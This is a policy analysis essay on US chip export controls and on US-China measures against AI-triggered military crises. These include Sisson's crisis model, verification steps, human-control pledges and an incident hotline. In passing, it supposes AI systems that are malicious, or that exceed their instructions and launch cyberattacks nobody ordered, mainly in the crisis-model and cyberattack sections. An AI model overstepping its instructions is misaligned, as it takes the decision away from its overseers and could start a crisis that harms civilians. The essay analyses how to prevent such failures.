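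Chan's testimony is the most useful overall assessment, partly because it supports some of each side's case. He concludes that controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term. In April 2026, China's best models still trailed American ones by several months or more, and a shortage of capital contributed to the gap. Chinese labs stayed that close by using chips more efficiently, and probably by smuggling them, renting computing power abroad and training on the outputs of American models.

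He also thinks the controls may speed up China's chip industry in the long run. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese suppliers had 41 percent by 2025. Ryan Hass, another contributor to the 2025 collection, concedes that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the controls, but argues that they made the effort larger and faster. Chan would keep the controls and focus the government mostly on American power supply, open models and research computing, a position close to the one Sisson and her co-authors took in 2022.

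### Whether controls slow China's military AI

China has a large shortage of computing power. Even if Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The research group Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times Huawei's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

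Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and projects that it will reach the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028. The center's computers draw about 170 megawatts, while American data centers, according to Chan, are reaching a gigawatt, several times as much.

China is adapting quickly all the same. Chan told the committee that Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its latest chips, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026, and that their design makes it easier for Chinese developers to switch from Nvidia's. The gap can stay large even so, because engineers can learn to use Huawei's chips well while China still has far too few of them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer to train new models on Western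 chips for at least a few years, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unreliable. Horinger probably runs on Huawei's older Ascend 910B and 910C chips, so it doesn't show what the newer ones can do.

Neither the size of Horinger nor Huawei's output measures military capability. A program that finds ships in satellite pictures needs a tiny fraction of the computing power that a leading language model does, and many weapons work well with older chips. A government that is short of advanced chips can also give its armed forces priority over commercial users. Horinger alone would provide enough computing power for much military work. Controls would matter more if China's military wanted to run large general-purpose models for planning or cyberattacks, especially in a war, when many units would need them at once.

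Sisson's article on the Pentagon adds another reason for caution, which is that a military can have access to the world's best technology and still fail to buy it or work out what to do with it. China's military may have the same trouble, or it may be better at turning mediocre AI into useful equipment. Chan found that export controls slowed China's AI companies. Showing that the controls also slowed its armed forces would require evidence of military systems that China delayed, cut back or abandoned for lack of chips, and neither Sisson nor her opponents offer any.

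## How the United States and China could reduce the risk of AI-powered military crises

The US and Chinese armed forces are already putting AI into sensors, command systems and weapons. Any of these systems could malfunction near the forces of a nuclear-armed rival, or a commander could use one recklessly. Sisson's main work on this danger is the crisis model in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which Brookings had published by mid-November 2025. She wanted it to help the two governments decide which dangers to work on first. She doesn't recommend particular rules, and the practical measures in the publication come from the three experts who replied to her.

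### The crisis model

Sisson defines an AI-powered military crisis as a confrontation between states that starts with the failure or use of an AI-enabled military platform, meaning any military hardware or system that contains an AI model. Her main concern is harm to civilians, including the possibility that such a crisis threatens human survival. Governance regimes are measures meant to make these crises less likely, such as requiring targeting software to pass certain tests. Preparedness regimes are measures meant to limit the harm if one happens, such as backup power for hospitals.

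Sisson divides a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Suppose the software on an American patrol drone mistakes a Chinese fishing boat for an attacking vessel. The error is the initiation, the drone's shot is the action, and the crew's death is the effect. China might respond by rescuing survivors, or by sending its own AI-guided drones to drive the Americans away. If one of those drones also misidentifies a target, it starts a second crisis within the first. Sisson therefore wants governments to consider rules for responses as well as for what she calls initiators, meaning whatever starts a crisis.

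She lists three kinds of technical failure that can be initiators:

- an error in the AI model that people can identify
- an error they can't identify, because the model is a black box or is itself malicious
- a signal that nature distorts by accident, for example during a solar storm

The other initiators are four kinds of government use:

- intentional disruption, such as corrupting data or flooding a system with it
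- intentional destruction, by cyberattack or physical force
- accidental or unauthorized disruption
- accidental or unauthorized destruction

The model's most useful feature is that it separates the cause of a crisis from what the other country sees. Chinese commanders would see a drone fire on a boat but would not know whether the cause was a software error, a disobedient officer or an order from Washington, although the right response is different in each case. Xiao Qian makes a similar point in the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, warning that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent.

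The categories can overlap. A drone that fires because of a bug is a technical failure, but it could also count as accidental destruction. The model is also better suited to AI that acts than to AI that advises. If a program wrongly reports an attack and a general answers with an ordinary missile, the other side sees a human attack with no sign of AI. Sisson counts analysis software as an AI-enabled platform, so her definition covers this case, but her account of the action phase doesn't describe it well. This gap is significant because participants in the 2019 UN workshop worried most about systems that advise commanders.

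### Choosing what to govern first

Sisson thinks the two governments must agree on how to rank the dangers before they can agree on what to do about them. She offers three criteria. The first is risk, which she defines as the probability of a crisis multiplied by the seriousness of its effects. The second is volume, the number of foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could cause a crisis. The third is maturity, or how soon the system will be ready for military use.

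The methods can give different answers. The table compares two imaginary systems, and all its numbers are invented.

| | Patrol drones | Missile-warning software |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of a crisis, in points | 20 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a crisis each year | 10% | 0.05% to 1% |
| Probability × seriousness | 2 | 0.5 to 10 |
| Foreseeable scenarios | 12 | 4 |
| Ready for use | now | in 5 years |

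If experts settled on a 0.5 percent chance for the warning software, its risk score would be 5, ranking it above the drones. The drones rank first by number of scenarios or by readiness. But the experts would have trouble defending 0.5 percent, because there are hardly any past crises of this kind from which to calculate a better estimate. The software has the higher risk score only if the true figure is above 0.2 percent, and the plausible range includes figures on both sides of that threshold.

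Sisson acknowledges this problem and finds faults in the other methods too, because nobody can foresee every scenario and predictions about when a system will be ready go out of date. She also says governments can combine any of the methods with the severity of harm to civilians. In the example, multiplying the number of scenarios by their severity gives 240 for the drones and 4,000 for the warning software, which reverses the ranking by volume. Whether governments count severity can therefore matter more than which of the three methods they pick.

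She doesn't prefer any of these methods, because she sees no basis for thinking that one would reduce crises better than another. She attributes this uncertainty to the current state of the technology and of relations between the two countries, but says it is no excuse for inaction. Her position leaves negotiators without a way to settle a disagreement. Each government will be tempted to choose whichever method ranks the other's weapons highest. Scenario counts would be especially easy to manipulate, since a negotiator could split "drone hits a boat" into a dozen cases, one for each kind of boat.

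Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS proposes a hybrid approach in his reply to Sisson. The two countries would start with systems close to deployment and keep watching immature ones, which might come into use suddenly. In the example, they would negotiate about the drones now and monitor the warning software. This seems the most practical approach, but by the time a dangerous system is nearly ready, its owner has paid for it and may be unwilling to give it up.

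All these rankings also leave out whether each danger has a workable remedy. The two countries may do better to start with a moderate danger that a phone call could defuse than with a grave one that neither side can control.

### What each side could check

In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl, a former undersecretary of defense for policy, focuses on the difficulty of verifying limits on military AI. Arms control is hard when inspectors can't tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and he says AI adds a second difficulty. A hacking tool may sit on either a civilian or a military network, and even among military drones or satellites, an observer can hardly tell which ones run AI. An inspection thorough enough to find out might reveal weaknesses or help spies, so governments would have good reason to refuse it.

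Kahl therefore looks for "no-regrets" steps, which would be worth taking even without verification. His list is separate from Sisson's model, although he uses her categories in parts of it. He suggests that the two countries:

- agree on a common classification of failures and incidents, and on definitions of terms such as "accidental disruption"
- exchange their principles for testing military AI, and documents about the process, but not the code
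- notify each other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, then share safety lessons
- set standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled platform does something unintended
- protect official channels against AI-generated fakes, with agreed ways to verify a voice or a text
- require a human to authorize any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as when one country's jets intercept the other's
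- pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems (NC3)

Some of these steps avoid the problem he describes much better than others. Exercise notification largely avoids it, because the other country can watch a drone swarm fly and compare it with the notice. Human authorization does not, because the pilot of an intercepted plane can see a missile but not who approved it. The rule might still be worth having, because neither side normally wants to fire in a routine encounter. Each would give up little by requiring a person's approval, and doing so would prevent some accidents even if the other country never checked.

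Sun distinguishes systems in which a human must approve each action, systems that a human supervises and can stop, and systems that run without human approval or supervision. He would allow the last kind for some surveillance and logistics, but not for nuclear command or for choosing targets in lethal operations. He also warns that in many systems, the nominal human controller only gives formal approval, so he would want governments to show that human control is real rather than only promise it.

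He is right about the danger, but real control is even harder to demonstrate than the presence of AI. An inspector would need to know how long the operator had to decide, what the screen showed and how often operators rejected the machine's advice. Sun's proposed logs of AI errors would help a military learn about its own systems, but if it shared them, a rival would also learn how to fool those systems.

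Sun also wants the major powers to agree on "red lines," uses of military AI that are off limits. He recommends practical steps, including advance notice of deployments and joint crisis simulations. He would improve each side's ability to work out what the other intends when a system activates, rather than try to separate nuclear from conventional delivery systems, since many missiles, bombers and satellites serve both purposes.

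### Whether trust has to come first

Xiao Qian thinks the main obstacle is political. In her reply to Sisson, she describes American and Chinese competition in AI as a security dilemma, in which each state arms to protect itself, the other can't be sure of its intentions and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. She complains about American export controls in particular, and calls rebuilding basic trust the only viable way forward.

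That claim is too strong. Rivals use confidence-building measures because they don't trust each other. These measures, such as notifications and exchanges of information, lower the risk that one state will misread another's actions. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, looks to the measures that the United States and the Soviet Union adopted during the Cold War. Xiao's practical advice is also milder than her diagnosis. She suggests that each country mark off the areas where it won't cooperate, stop enlarging them, and begin exchanges on less sensitive matters such as safety principles. She thinks a technical discussion of Sisson's rankings would be a constructive start. Trust probably matters most for measures that expose something secret, such as error logs, and much less for a notice about an exercise.

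Xiao also thinks Sisson is touching on the security dilemma when she says that nobody can estimate the probability of a crisis. This seems a stretch, because two close allies would also lack the data to make that estimate.

In reply to critics, Sisson accepts that the model leaves out technical detail and politics. She found that most discussion of military AI was either too technical for decision-makers to use or too abstract to act on, so she started from general categories instead of actual or imagined incidents. She says her goal is "not to prove or to predict" but to be useful to people from both countries when the politics allow.

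This is a fair reply to the complaint about missing detail but a weaker defense of the rankings. A tool for structuring talks is most valuable when the parties disagree, and Sisson doesn't say how they should choose when they do. Nobody appears to have tested her claim that the model is useful. Researchers could do so by giving it to some mixed groups of American and Chinese experts and not to others, then seeing which groups agreed on more priorities.

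### Promises of human control

The two governments have found it easiest to agree on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." That promise took a year of "grinding diplomacy," according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), even though both sides probably gave up little, since neither was known to want a machine to make the decision.

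The 2024 commitment covers the decision to launch nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. If a president ordered a launch because an AI program had falsely detected incoming missiles, a human would still have made the decision. A broader commitment will be hard to reach. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) unrealistic and says both countries should consider AI's possible benefits there. He would examine nuclear operations step by step to find red lines that both could accept. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) proposes putting the 2024 commitment in writing and verifying it as rigorously as the superpowers once verified warhead counts. Inspectors could not check it the way they count warheads, because a launch decision may never happen and no government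 would let a rival watch one.

Broader agreements have had less success. In February 2026 neither the United States nor China signed a summit declaration on military AI, although 35 other countries did. Their refusal suggests that they prefer to deal with each other directly, but it doesn't show that they reject every limit. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, thinks a major global convention is unlikely in the short term. Sisson includes binding agreements among the possible tools in her crisis model, but she doesn't take a position there on a treaty about autonomous weapons or, it seems, in any of her main papers on AI.

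The newest promise covers more than nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20, 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As in 2024, the chip controls didn't prevent an agreement, even though the Commerce Department had tightened them that same week.

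Bessent's wording is ambiguous. He spoke of "any military decisions," but also said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. One drone firing on one boat is probably not a major operation, so the narrower version would not cover the routine encounters that worry Kahl. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control," and the American and Chinese experts' glossaries already differ on what meaningful human control requires. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

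### Cyberattacks that nobody ordered

Sisson made a more specific proposal two months before Shenzhen. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) has one American and one Chinese author, evidently Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes the proposals the two made that month. Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might be unable to tell this from a deliberate attack.

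In her model's terms, this rule covers accidental and unauthorized cyberattacks but not intentional ones. It is therefore narrower than the ban on attacking NC3 that she called for in 2021, and governments would find it easier to accept because they could still order such an attack. Jiang's red lines are similar. He would prohibit AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and he wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also asks for a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

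Neither country could easily confirm that a person had ordered a particular intrusion, so the rule would work mainly through each military's own design choices, such as building hacking tools that wait for approval before they enter certain networks. But if both governments promise that only humans start these attacks, the victim of an accident has more reason to assume that someone ordered it. The promise would therefore work best together with a quick way to explain accidents.

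### Talks and a hotline

Jiang proposes a military hotline. One country's defensive AI might react automatically to suspicious activity on its networks, and the other country might mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate. The first government could call to explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorized, or that it was still investigating. In Sisson's model, the call would come before the response, while there was still time to prevent a second crisis.

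The governments have since agreed to something similar. They held one official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it stalled, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to open government talks again. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted a modest exchange of technical practices that excluded export controls and included technical experts alongside senior officials. At the September summit in Washington, the two countries established a regular dialogue, with the next session due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents.

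Lonergan classes both as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI and have no means of verification or enforcement. It isn't clear that the channel is for military accidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither passage mentions armed forces or weapons. By mid-November, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear whether the November session took place.

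Past experience with hotlines is discouraging. Carla Freeman, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins cited by Baptista and Chen, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. Freeman says no one in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. An automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over in minutes, before Chinese officials were ready to talk.

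Even a call that gets through may not be convincing, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also say it was an accident. The caller would need to back the claim with a sacrifice or with something the other side could check, such as shutting the system down while the other side watched. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Kahl's exercise notices would be an easy way to start one. If the two militaries sent them through the new channel every few weeks, they would soon learn whether anyone answers.
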